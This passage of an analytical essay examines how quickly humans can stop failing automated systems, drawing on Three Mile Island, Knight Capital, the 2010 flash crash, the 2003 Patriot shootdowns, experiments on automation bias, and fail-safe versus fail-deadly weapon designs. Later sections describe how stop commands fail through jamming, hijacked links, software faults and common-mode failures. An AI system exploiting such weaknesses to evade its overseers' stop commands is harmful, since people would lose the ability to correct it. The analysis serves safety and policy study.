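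Within 13 seconds, several automatic safety systems and the operators had responded, but none of their actions dealt with either valve. Scharre, whose account follows Perrow's, says the operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes. By then a third of the water in the core had escaped. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost about $1 billion.

The operators knew almost at once that something was wrong, so nearly all the delay came from the second step. The control room had some 2,000 alarms, and nobody could tell which instruments to trust. UNIDIR adds that the operators disbelieved some readings because they did not fit their idea of how the plant could behave. Some of their corrective actions in the meantime were wrong. The fifth step was also slow, because the core kept producing heat after the nuclear chain reaction had stopped.

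The American brokerage Knight Capital had a much faster failure on 1 August 2012. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings. Knight was installing new software on eight servers that sent its orders to the stock market, and a technician missed one. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and some of the new orders activated it.

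The old program divided each customer's order into smaller ones and originally stopped when it had filled the whole order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted completed trades and had not retested the program. The server therefore kept sending new orders for customers whose orders it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million.

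Between about 8 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw large holdings building up in one account, but they could not quickly work out where the holdings came from because the account received trades from several sources.

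The technology team then looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, the team removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse, because the old program then started on those servers too.

Knight could have disconnected the system before understanding the fault, and the SEC criticised the firm for having no clear guidance on when to do that. A rule to stop first and diagnose later takes diagnosis out of the time between failure and correction, and diagnosis was the longest step at both Knight and Three Mile Island. The rule suits a drone patrolling a quiet border, where a few hours without the drone would do little harm. A nuclear plant can't use it in the same way, because operators have to keep the core cool even after they shut the reactor down.

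An automatic limit could have stopped the trading faster than any person. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion short, meaning it had sold shares it did not own. A connected limit would have worked like a small magazine in a gun, ending the failure no matter how long people took to understand it.

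Both accidents are well known partly because the corrections took so long. Faults that an operator fixes in 10 seconds rarely lead to an official investigation, so these cases cannot establish a typical correction time. They show that experienced staff can notice a failure early and still need minutes or hours to stop it.

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Three Mile Island is the textbook case for Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which traces them to two properties of a system. The first is complexity, which lets parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, as when a leaky seal shut off the cooling pumps. The second is tight coupling, which Perrow, quoted by UNIDIR, defines as having "no slack or buffer or give between two items". A fault in one part then immediately affects the next.

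Both properties make it harder for a supervisor to stop a failure in time. Complexity lengthens t, because people take longer to understand what has gone wrong. Tight coupling shortens the time they have before the next harm. People may be able to manage a complex system if it leaves them enough time to think, or a fast one if its faults are obvious. The theory predicts serious accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.

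UNIDIR thinks this is likely true of at least some autonomous weapons, but it is less obviously true of all of them. The PMK-2 sea mine, for example, is much simpler than a nuclear power plant. Its users may still be unable to correct a mistake, but for a different reason: they have no contact with it.

In these terms, requiring a person's approval before each attack loosens the coupling, because one wrong attack can't lead straight to the next. Scharre compares this person to a circuit breaker in a financial market, a rule that halts trading when prices fall too quickly.

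Backup systems are a more obvious remedy, but they can make a system harder to understand. UNIDIR warns that each backup adds parts that can fail or interact unexpectedly, and that people may take more risks when they think a backup will protect them. Its example is the aircraft autopilot, which has many benefits but has contributed to accidents even when working correctly, because the pilots misunderstood what it was doing.

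Some researchers reject Perrow's conclusion that serious accidents are inevitable. They study "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work with unusually few accidents. They argue that an organisation can prevent accidents if it puts safety first, trains continually, lets people on the spot respond to surprises and learns from its mistakes. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories, and UNIDIR reproduces his comparison. Defenders of Perrow's "normal accident" theory reply that safety always competes with other goals, that nobody can train for an event they have not imagined, and that organisations hide or misreport their errors instead of learning from them.

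The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, which began after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, is a strong example for the optimists. A rear admiral told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. In the 40 years that followed, it lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. At the old rate, it would have lost about 13. The difference is large, though newer designs may explain part of it, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effect from the programme's.

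Scharre doubts that militaries could copy this success across all autonomous weapons. SUBSAFE belongs to one small community within one navy, and Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. SUBSAFE also sets standards for design, materials, construction and testing, so it mainly makes failures rarer and would not necessarily help a supervisor stop a weapon that had already failed. High-reliability organisations depend on alert people who can respond on the spot, and UNIDIR questions how well their methods would work for weapons that operate largely without direct human control.

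Knight's history supports the pessimists' view that organizations learn poorly from failures. In October 2011, 10 months before its much larger loss, one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market reopened, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist. The SEC found that Knight had not considered more broadly whether its controls could stop wrong orders from other systems or with other causes.

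The two theories are difficult to test against each other because "inevitable over a long enough time" does not specify a rate. Forty years without the loss of a certified submarine is compatible with both. The case for limiting damage potential depends only on the claim that nobody can rule out a failure, which is weaker than Perrow's claim. Many high-reliability researchers could accept it, since they describe successful organisations as constantly preoccupied with possible failure.

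### When automatic systems react to each other

A single failing weapon can do only as much harm as its ammunition allows. The total harm can exceed that limit if the weapon's attacks trigger automatic weapons on the other side, whose attacks then trigger more. Financial markets have already had a similar failure, in which separate automatic systems triggered one another.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash, American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. These figures come from *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the regulators' timeline at length.

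At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers can buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They were soon reselling the contracts to one another, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect (quoted in Mother Jones, 2010). In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the trade press report *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* (FOW).

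All this reselling counted as trading volume, and the fund's program sold more when volume rose. Each program could follow its instructions correctly while their combined effect pushed the price down.

The E-mini's price fell by more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28 p.m., when an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. By then, orders to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and it rose by 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

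CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders and led to the recovery. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but Kirilenko and colleagues also recommend short pauses of this kind. The regulators based part of their explanation on an early version of that paper, so it is not wholly independent of the official account. The timing makes it plausible that the pause led to the recovery, but one episode cannot prove that the price would have kept falling without it.

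The safeguard did not require anyone to notice or understand the crash. The steepest part of the fall lasted little more than half as long as the operators at Three Mile Island took to find the first valve. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, when the price was already rising again.

The pause applied only to the E-mini and did not immediately end the disruption in connected markets. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.

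Researchers and officials disagree about what caused the crash. In April 2015, the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a CFTC official said his conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance between orders to buy and sell. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last available orders at each price before slower traders could. Scharre finds that the analyses at least agree that automated trading worsened the fall.

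### From flash crash to flash war

Some researchers fear a military equivalent, which they call a "flash war". UNIDIR lists it among the possible causes of failure in autonomous weapons, as an inadvertent interaction with an adversary's systems. For example, two sides could begin fighting without either having decided to if a patrolling drone mistakenly fired across a border, the other side's automatic defences fired back, and the drone's side had weapons that automatically returned fire.

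A simple model shows why correction time would matter more here than with one failing weapon. Let q be the average number of attacks that each attack provokes, and let d be the time each response takes. After k rounds of responses, the total number of attacks is:

1 + q + q² + … + qᵏ

If q is less than 1, the exchange dies out, and the total stays below 1/(1 − q). If q is greater than 1, each round is larger than the one before until somebody stops the exchange or the weapons run out.

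If q is 2 and d is 10 seconds, the exchange between the two sides would reach 15 attacks after 30 seconds and 127 after 60. A single drone that makes a wrong attack every 10 seconds would make four in 30 seconds and seven in 60. Stopping the failure after 30 seconds instead of 60 would therefore prevent 112 attacks in the exchange and three by the single drone.

These values are invented. Real ones would be difficult to estimate because they would depend on the instructions in both sides' weapons, and as Scharre points out, competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms. Neither side could therefore test the interaction properly beforehand. Publishing the instructions could let an enemy predict a weapon's behaviour and provoke it deliberately. Requiring a person to approve each response would lengthen d and probably lower q, since some people would refuse.

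The analogy with markets exaggerates the danger in one respect, because many weapons are far slower than computer trading. Even at top speed, a Harpy needs more than three minutes to fly 10 kilometres. Opposing drones that far apart would leave people time to intervene that nobody had during the flash crash, although guns and missiles at close range would not.

War would be worse in other respects. The exchange could stop all buyers and sellers at once because they all traded through it. War has no arbiter to call "time out", Scharre writes, so militaries have to build their own safeguards. Pausing its weapons would expose a military to an enemy that hasn't paused, which gives it a reason to hesitate at the third step, deciding.

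Market regulators have also had far more practice than militaries. After 2010, they introduced circuit breakers for falling share prices, which halted trading more than 1,000 times across several exchanges on one day in August 2015. Militaries could rehearse with their own systems, but they would have few chances to observe an enemy's.

A pause might also achieve less in a war than in a market. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising American regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well in 2010, but could be too short if important news was moving the market. In the flash crash, prices recovered because little had happened to justify their fall. A mistaken attack that kills people gives the other side a reason to retaliate, and it may still want to after a pause.

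A false alarm may be hard to clear up even when two governments have a direct line to each other. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought that a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, and he reported a malfunction. He was right, as sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellite alarm. Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to respond to a real attack. They could have called Washington on a hotline, but Scharre points out that they could not have relied on a denial, since the Americans would also have denied a real attack.

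## Supervisors who can stop a weapon but do not

Petrov was right to doubt his computer. Other operators have trusted a wrong identification or pressed a button without knowing what it would do. An approval step or a stop button lowers a weapon's damage potential only if the person using it recognises a mistake and acts in time.

Supervisors often fail to stop a weapon because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving an attack on a friendly aircraft. In an error of omission, the person does nothing because the machine gave no warning. Omission is the greater danger for a supervisor who has only a stop button, since a weapon that has misidentified its target will not warn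 of the error.

Attention also fades when a machine is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Supervisors could therefore become slower to catch failures as better software makes failures rarer.

Even an alert supervisor may have nothing to check the machine's answer against, or no time to check it. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a fighter pilot in combat who receives a list of possible targets from an accompanying drone, and argues that the pilot could overlook one civilian aircraft on it. Staff at headquarters are also under pressure. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the American 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting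 cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. They used the Maven Smart System, software that helps to find and identify targets. People still make the decisions, but far fewer of them are in a position to notice a mistake.

How much an approval step helps depends on how many wrong targets the operator refuses. Suppose the hypothetical drone with eight missiles has faulty software and asks for approval to attack eight wrong targets in turn. It makes 0.8 wrong attacks on average if the operator approves one in ten, 5.3 if the operator approves two thirds, and eight if the operator approves everything, the same as with no operator. However, the operator may discover after one attack that it was wrong, and refuse the rest. Approval protects people both by screening each target and by creating a pause in which somebody can end the series. American air-defence crews failed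 to screen targets correctly in 2003, but the pauses probably still saved lives.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Scharre describes both cases, using a report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, and work by Army researchers.

On 24 March 2003, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars and would have been a legitimate target. A separate identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which lets aircraft identify themselves to friendly radars, should have revealed the error but failed. The battery was in a semi-autonomous mode, but its operator accepted the identification and authorised the attack, which killed the crew.

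The Defense Science Board noted that the IFF system had performed poorly in many training exercises before this failure, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. An internal Army investigation criticised the culture among Patriot crews of "trusting the system without question." Scharre counts the software, the IFF and the operator as three independent safeguards that failed together, but the operator was hardly independent of the software if the approval was based on the software's output.

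A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and its pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. Nobody died.

After the Tornado's loss, American forces kept their Patriots on standby to prevent automatic attacks. On 2 April, one battery detected what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. The signal was false, probably because of electromagnetic interference, and the crew's non-standard arrangement of radars may have contributed. The operator, who did not know the signal was false, switched the battery from standby to "ready" to prepare for an attack. But the battery was in an automatic mode, in which "ready" allowed it to fire at any active threat. It launched at once, and the missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed the pilot.

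Investigators never established why the missile targeted the Hornet. Its seeker may have picked up the fighter because the plane was nearby. The operator had either forgotten the automatic mode or never known about it.

Automation bias explains the Tornado's loss better than the Hornet's. The operator in the Hornet case believed a false signal, but it was reasonable to prepare for an apparent missile attack. The fatal mistake was misunderstanding what the switch did. Telling operators to be more sceptical of the machine would not necessarily have prevented that mistake, but a display that clearly showed the firing mode might have.

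The two shootdowns were 18% of the Patriots' 11 engagements in the campaign, an error rate that Army investigators called "unacceptable." With so few engagements, one mistake fewer would have halved that rate. The risk to a pilot on a given flight was much lower. The coalition flew 41,000 sorties while 60 Patriot batteries were in the field, and lost one aircraft to Patriots for every 20,500 sorties.

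According to the Defense Science Board, Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Scharre uses this to show how misleading a small probability can be. A weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft would do so about 100 times in a million encounters, yet policymakers who saw that probability in test results might reasonably think the weapon safe.

Scharre argues that people nevertheless kept the two mistaken shootdowns from being followed by many more. He imagines a fully autonomous Patriot that nobody could observe or stop. The unusual circumstances of the Hornet's loss would probably not have recurred, but the misidentification and IFF failure that led to the Tornado's loss could well have, given enough encounters. Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. Scharre thinks a fully autonomous Patriot could have kept attacking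 friendly aircraft until it ran out of ammunition.

This is plausible, though nobody can test it. It supports letting people change how a weapon operates after a mistake, which is a narrower requirement than having them approve every shot. Requiring the operator's approval did not save the Tornado. The harm was limited because people learned of the mistake and changed how the batteries operated, which they could also have done with a supervised weapon that fired without approval. Their precaution was imperfect, because a battery on standby could still be in automatic mode. In semi-autonomous mode, the second battery would not have fired until the operator approved, and the false signal might have vanished or aroused suspicion in the meantime.

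Scharre reports that the Army has since corrected the problems in the equipment and the training.

### Operator, moral agent and fail-safe

Scharre separates three roles a person can have in an attack. The essential operator does something the weapon needs in order to hit its target. The moral agent judges whether the attack is justified, for example whether destroying the target is worth the likely harm to civilians. The fail-safe steps in when the weapon malfunctions or the situation changes.

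The F-15E crew that steered a weapon away from a church in 1999 had all three roles at once. As essential operators, they flew the weapon, an AGM-130, which needed remote control. As moral agents, they decided that a suspected radar was not worth destroying what appeared to be a church. As fail-safes, they called off an attack they had begun on coordinates from an operations centre. Video reviewed after the flight unmistakably showed the church, but nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

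A crew dropping a satellite-guided bomb would not have to steer it. They could still be moral agents and fail-safes if they had a view of the target, a link to the bomb and enough time, but nothing would force them to look. The F-15E's weapons officer was watching the screen in the last 12 seconds because the weapon would have missed without steering.

Scharre expects automation to take over the essential operator's role in many weapons, often with greater accuracy, and thinks the other two roles will be far harder to automate. If he is right, people will no longer do the work that keeps them attentive, though their remaining duties will still require attention. Airline pilots are already in a similar position, as they mostly watch an autopilot that seldom requires intervention.

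Scharre's example of a good division of labour is C-RAM, a system that defends American bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Its radars automatically find and track incoming rounds, and its software marks a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft. The operator does not aim the guns. One operator Scharre quotes describes the job as making a final check that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and then pressing a button to authorise the attack.

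The military designed C-RAM after the Patriot shootdowns, and it does not rely on an alert operator to protect friendly aircraft that it is tracking. The operator is there to handle situations the designers did not foresee. Scharre thinks this arrangement combines the strengths of human and machine, but warns that operators who trust the machine as the Patriot crews did would be in the loop in name only. He gives no figures on how often C-RAM operators refuse an attack, or how often they should have. Operators are also less able to catch mistakes if they see only the radar's classification and have no other view of the sky.

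### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from experiments in which people judge something, receive advice from a machine and may then change their minds. That task is more like approving an attack than watching a weapon that is already firing.

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Each cadet saw ten aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then gave an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadet could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

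In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they include rounds in which the advice was correct. The researchers estimated that, when the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and attitudes to AI.

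The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft. In practice rounds without advice, they got 77% right, against 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to a machine's. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill doesn't seem to explain all of it. Military training might explain the rest, but the cadets differed from the public in other ways too, and the surveys were three years apart. The researchers say they cannot prove training was the cause.

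The cadets paid more attention than the public to how reliable the adviser was supposed to be. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described it as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The public switched almost equally often with either description.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, a sign of "algorithm aversion", or too little trust in machines. That figure is doubtful because the advice was correct in only about half of these rounds, so people would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes many people who answered correctly from the start and had no reason to switch.

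The 702 members of the public came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They found that people with a middling background in AI switched after its advice most often, 25% of the time, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. These figures include switches that corrected a mistake, so they measure reliance on AI rather than how often it misled people.

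Advice can also change moral judgements. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a field study in which 62 American cadets worked for three months with an adviser in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for 21. Afterwards, each cadet answered a dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in a war, then received written advice to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty cadets (48%) changed their answers, and the share was almost the same for those with a robot adviser (49%) as for those with a human one (48%). When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 changed again.

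A person who is supposed to act as a moral agent may therefore be easy to sway, although the study had no group that reconsidered without advice. The similar results for robots and people suggest that some apparent trust in machines is ordinary deference to a colleague.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most alarming results. Participants in a simulated drone campaign saw a reminder that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, eight images appeared for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, which contradicted the participant at random in half the rounds. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.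 The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and participants did not learn during the task whether they or the robot had been right.

| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct identifications before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
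| Correct identifications after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Online participants did worse than chance after a disagreement because they gave way so often. Someone who is right 65% of the time and always gives way when contradicted at random will end up right in only 35% of those cases.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, a life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than one on a screen. Online, participants gave way to a humanlike robot 67.9% of the time and to a plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box 65.1% of the time. Participants' confidence in their first answer mattered more. Those who held firm had rated it at about 66 out of 100, and those who gave way at about 50.

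Holbrook and colleagues' participants deferred much more often than the cadets did, though the rates are not directly comparable. The task probably explains part of the difference, because the cadets could check the aircraft's features against a guide, while the drone participants had to remember a symbol that had disappeared. If so, giving operators a separate source of information could help more than telling them to be careful. The Tornado's loss fits this, because the IFF signal that should have contradicted the software was missing.

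Such experiments may exaggerate how often professionals defer to machines. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the others used online workers who had no stake in the result and earned more by finishing quickly. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures and call for tests with trained personnel. However, the operator who approved the attack on the Tornado was trained and had every reason to avoid a mistake.

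These experiments show how people respond when a machine makes a recommendation and waits for a response. None of them measures errors of omission, so they provide little evidence about whether a supervisor would notice a wrong attack that nobody asked them to approve.

### Heller's objection to the ideal supervisor

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Kevin Jon Heller (2023), a professor of international law, argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and reliably acts as intended. He says no such soldier exists. Decades of psychological research have found that biases, emotions and physical limits distort people's decisions, especially in danger. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than human soldiers do.

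The experiments on automation bias support part of his case, but people also make the opposite mistake and overrule a system that is right. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgement instead.

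But a person can serve as a fail-safe even if their judgement is poor on average, as long as they make different mistakes from the machine and can halt a series of attacks. A supervisor who is worse than the software at identifying aircraft can still learn that a friendly aircraft is missing and order the battery to stop.

Automation bias threatens the first of those requirements. A supervisor who copies the machine's answer makes the same mistakes as the machine, so the approval step adds a delay without adding protection. Heller's evidence therefore matters even for the modest argument. It casts less doubt on the supervisor's ability to stop a series, because a downed friendly aircraft is much harder to explain away than a doubtful symbol on a screen.

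A poor supervisor can also block legitimate attacks, a harm usually missing from the fail-safe argument. Suppose a weapon selects 1,000 targets, of which 10 are wrong. A supervisor who refuses 70% of the wrong targets and mistakenly refuses 10% of the right ones would prevent seven wrong attacks and block 99 legitimate ones. If the weapon were defending a ship against missiles, 99 of them would get past it.

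Heller also argues that an autonomous weapon decides nothing, because it carries out targeting rules that people gave it, and that a person has therefore made the moral decision before the launch. This is true but incomplete. In Kosovo, somebody had also made a decision before the launch, by sending the crew the coordinates. The crew reversed it because 12 seconds before impact they could see something that the people in the operations centre had not taken into account. Software could also learn to recognise churches, but only if its designers had thought of them in advance.

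### What training and design can change

The evidence that training reduces automation bias is encouraging but thin. The West Point results are consistent with such an effect, as is the finding that people who know the most about AI rely on it less than people with moderate knowledge. Neither comes from an experiment that trained some people and not others. Scharre reports that Patriot operators now practise scenarios like the Tornado's, but he gives no measure of how much less they trust the system as a result. Even so, by October 2024 nearly 60 countries had signed up to a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias.

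Researchers have directly tested changes to how a machine presents its advice, mostly outside the military. Holbrook and colleagues point to an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals, in which "cognitive forcing" reduced people's excessive trust in AI. Cognitive forcing designs make people think for themselves, for instance by having them deliberate before they see the machine's answer or by showing the answer only if they ask for it. It is unknown whether this would work for decisions about killing. Holbrook's participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it, so making people answer first is not enough when they are unsure and have nothing to check.

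Having the system explain its output is a less certain remedy. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the best designs encourage people to verify the output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas, 2026) also describes mixed results from attempts to reduce over-reliance. Some attempts seem to have made it worse by implying that the AI suited the operator's task better than it did.

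Other measures do not rely on changing anyone's habits. C-RAM's protected zones around friendly aircraft work whether or not the operator is paying attention. If the Patriot had required a separate command to fire after somebody switched it to "ready", the switch alone could not have launched the missile that killed the Hornet's pilot.

Making an operator think longer also delays the decision. The delay may mean only a missed target if the weapon waits for approval, but it allows more wrong attacks if the weapon keeps attacking until somebody stops it. Deliberation is therefore better suited to approving attacks than to stopping them. Where stopping is safe, operators need the kind of rule that Knight Capital lacked, which is to stop the system first and diagnose the problem later.

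## Weapons that can no longer be reached or stopped

Even a quick and sceptical supervisor can stop a weapon only if the weapon receives the command and still obeys it. If it doesn't, clearer displays and better training do not shorten the correction time, which lasts until contact returns or the weapon runs out of ammunition or fuel.

### Why a stop command may not work

An enemy can jam a drone's radio link by flooding its frequencies with noise. If this cuts off only the video, the operator can no longer see a mistake but may still be able to call the drone back. If it cuts off the commands, the operator may see a mistake but be unable to stop it. Jamming can also block satellite navigation, and a drone that has lost its position may search the wrong area.

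Jamming that lasts for only part of a flight can still allow more wrong attacks. Suppose the hypothetical drone with eight missiles makes one wrong attack every 10 minutes, and its supervisor normally needs 25 minutes to stop it, which allows three wrong attacks. If jamming starts at the first wrong attack and lasts 20 minutes, and the supervisor learns nothing until it ends, the correction time rises to 45 minutes and the drone makes five wrong attacks. If the jamming lasts 45 minutes, the correction time rises to 70 minutes, which is long enough for the drone to fire all eight missiles.

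A link can also fail without enemy interference. Radio waves travel poorly through seawater, and Scharre notes that communication is difficult in underwater operations. A weapon's own movement can also break the link. The Hornet, an attack drone used in Ukraine, communicates with its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reports that a steep dive can make its antenna lose the satellites. The dive comes at the end of the attack, when the target is closest and the picture is best, which is the stage at which the F-15E crew over Serbia recognised the church.

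Other weapons, such as the PMK-2 sea mine and possibly the Harpy, were designed without a recall function, so the correction time can last as long as the weapon stays active. Better equipment or training for the operators cannot change this.

A weapon may also receive a command but not carry it out because its software has failed. Even if it attacks nothing, it can cause trouble, because friendly forces would have to keep away from it. Scharre credits John Borrie, a UNIDIR researcher, with comparing such a weapon to a minefield laid by accident. Unlike mines, the weapon could move around, so the area they must avoid might be much larger.

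Finally, an enemy might take over the link, send its own commands and shut out the operator. The intruder would then pick the wrong targets deliberately, whereas a malfunctioning weapon hits them by chance. Scharre thinks people are harder to turn against their own side. A soldier ordered to attack friendly forces can dismiss the order as a trick, and one given the coordinates of their own base can assume somebody made an error. Designers could build some of this protection into a weapon, for example with a no-fire zone around friendly bases like the ones C-RAM draws around aircraft. But an intruder with enough control over the software might be able to remove the zone.

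### Why physical access matters

The supervised weapons that armed forces used when Scharre wrote were on bases or on crewed ships and ground vehicles. Their operators could send commands by wire, which radio jamming does not affect. If the commands failed, somebody could walk over to the weapon and disable it.

A remote supervisor can stop a weapon only by sending a command over a radio link and through software on the weapon, which may be the software that has failed. Scharre is concerned about common-mode failures, in which one cause makes several systems fail together. For instance, a hacker might make the weapon attack the wrong targets and also block the command to stop.

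A stop command gives less protection if the faults that cause targeting errors can also disable it. Suppose, for illustration, that the targeting software fails on one mission in 1,000 and the stop command fails one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, both happen on one mission in 100,000. If every targeting fault also disables the stop command, both happen on one mission in 1,000, and the command gives no protection against those faults. Testing the command on a weapon that is working properly would not reveal the difference.

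A person next to a machine may still be unable to stop it if its controls depend on software. Scharre mentions two hackers who revealed in 2015 that they could remotely take over the transmission, steering and brakes of certain cars on the road. The driver of such a car could not be sure that pressing the brake pedal would slow it down. An independent cut-off has to work even if an attacker controls the computer, as a switch that physically disconnects the power does.

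People must also be able to approach the weapon safely. Scharre suggests that unattended uncrewed vehicles might need some automatic defence against tampering, and thinks non-lethal measures would probably work best. Another reason to keep them non-lethal is that a vehicle that fires at anyone who touches it might also fire at a technician who has come to switch it off.

None of this helps with a drone that is already in the air. But designers can build in a timer that disables the drone's weapons after a set period, as international law already requires of some land mines. The timer limits the correction time even if no one can contact the drone. Until it runs out, the damage depends on what the drone does on its own.

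### Fail-safe, fail-dangerous and fail-deadly

Scharre sorts the possible instructions for a weapon that has lost contact into three groups.

A fail-safe weapon attacks only targets that a person approved before contact was lost. It may protect itself by jamming or other non-lethal means, but it may not use lethal force against a new threat.

A fail-dangerous weapon follows the same rule for offensive attacks but may also use limited, proportionate lethal force to defend itself.

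A fail-deadly weapon may attack new targets that nobody has approved, and may defend itself with lethal force as well.

A weapon that is fail-safe in Scharre's sense may still go on to destroy something, whereas a fail-safe machine in engineering usually goes into a harmless state, like a lift that stops when its cable breaks. He compares such a weapon to today's homing missiles, torpedoes and cruise missiles.

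To apply the three rules to the eight-missile drone, suppose it normally needs approval for each attack, has no approved targets left, and loses contact with eight hours of flying time remaining. Its software is faulty. If it is free to choose targets, it makes one wrong attack every 10 minutes. If it may only defend itself, every 40 minutes it mistakes something harmless for an attacker and fires. The operator needs five minutes to stop it once contact returns. The results below are measured from the first mistake, which in this example comes just as contact breaks.

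| Contact lost for | Correction time | Wrong attacks, fail-safe | Wrong attacks, fail-dangerous | Wrong attacks, fail-deadly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 60 minutes | 65 minutes | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| The rest of the flight | 8 hours | 0 | 8 | 8 |

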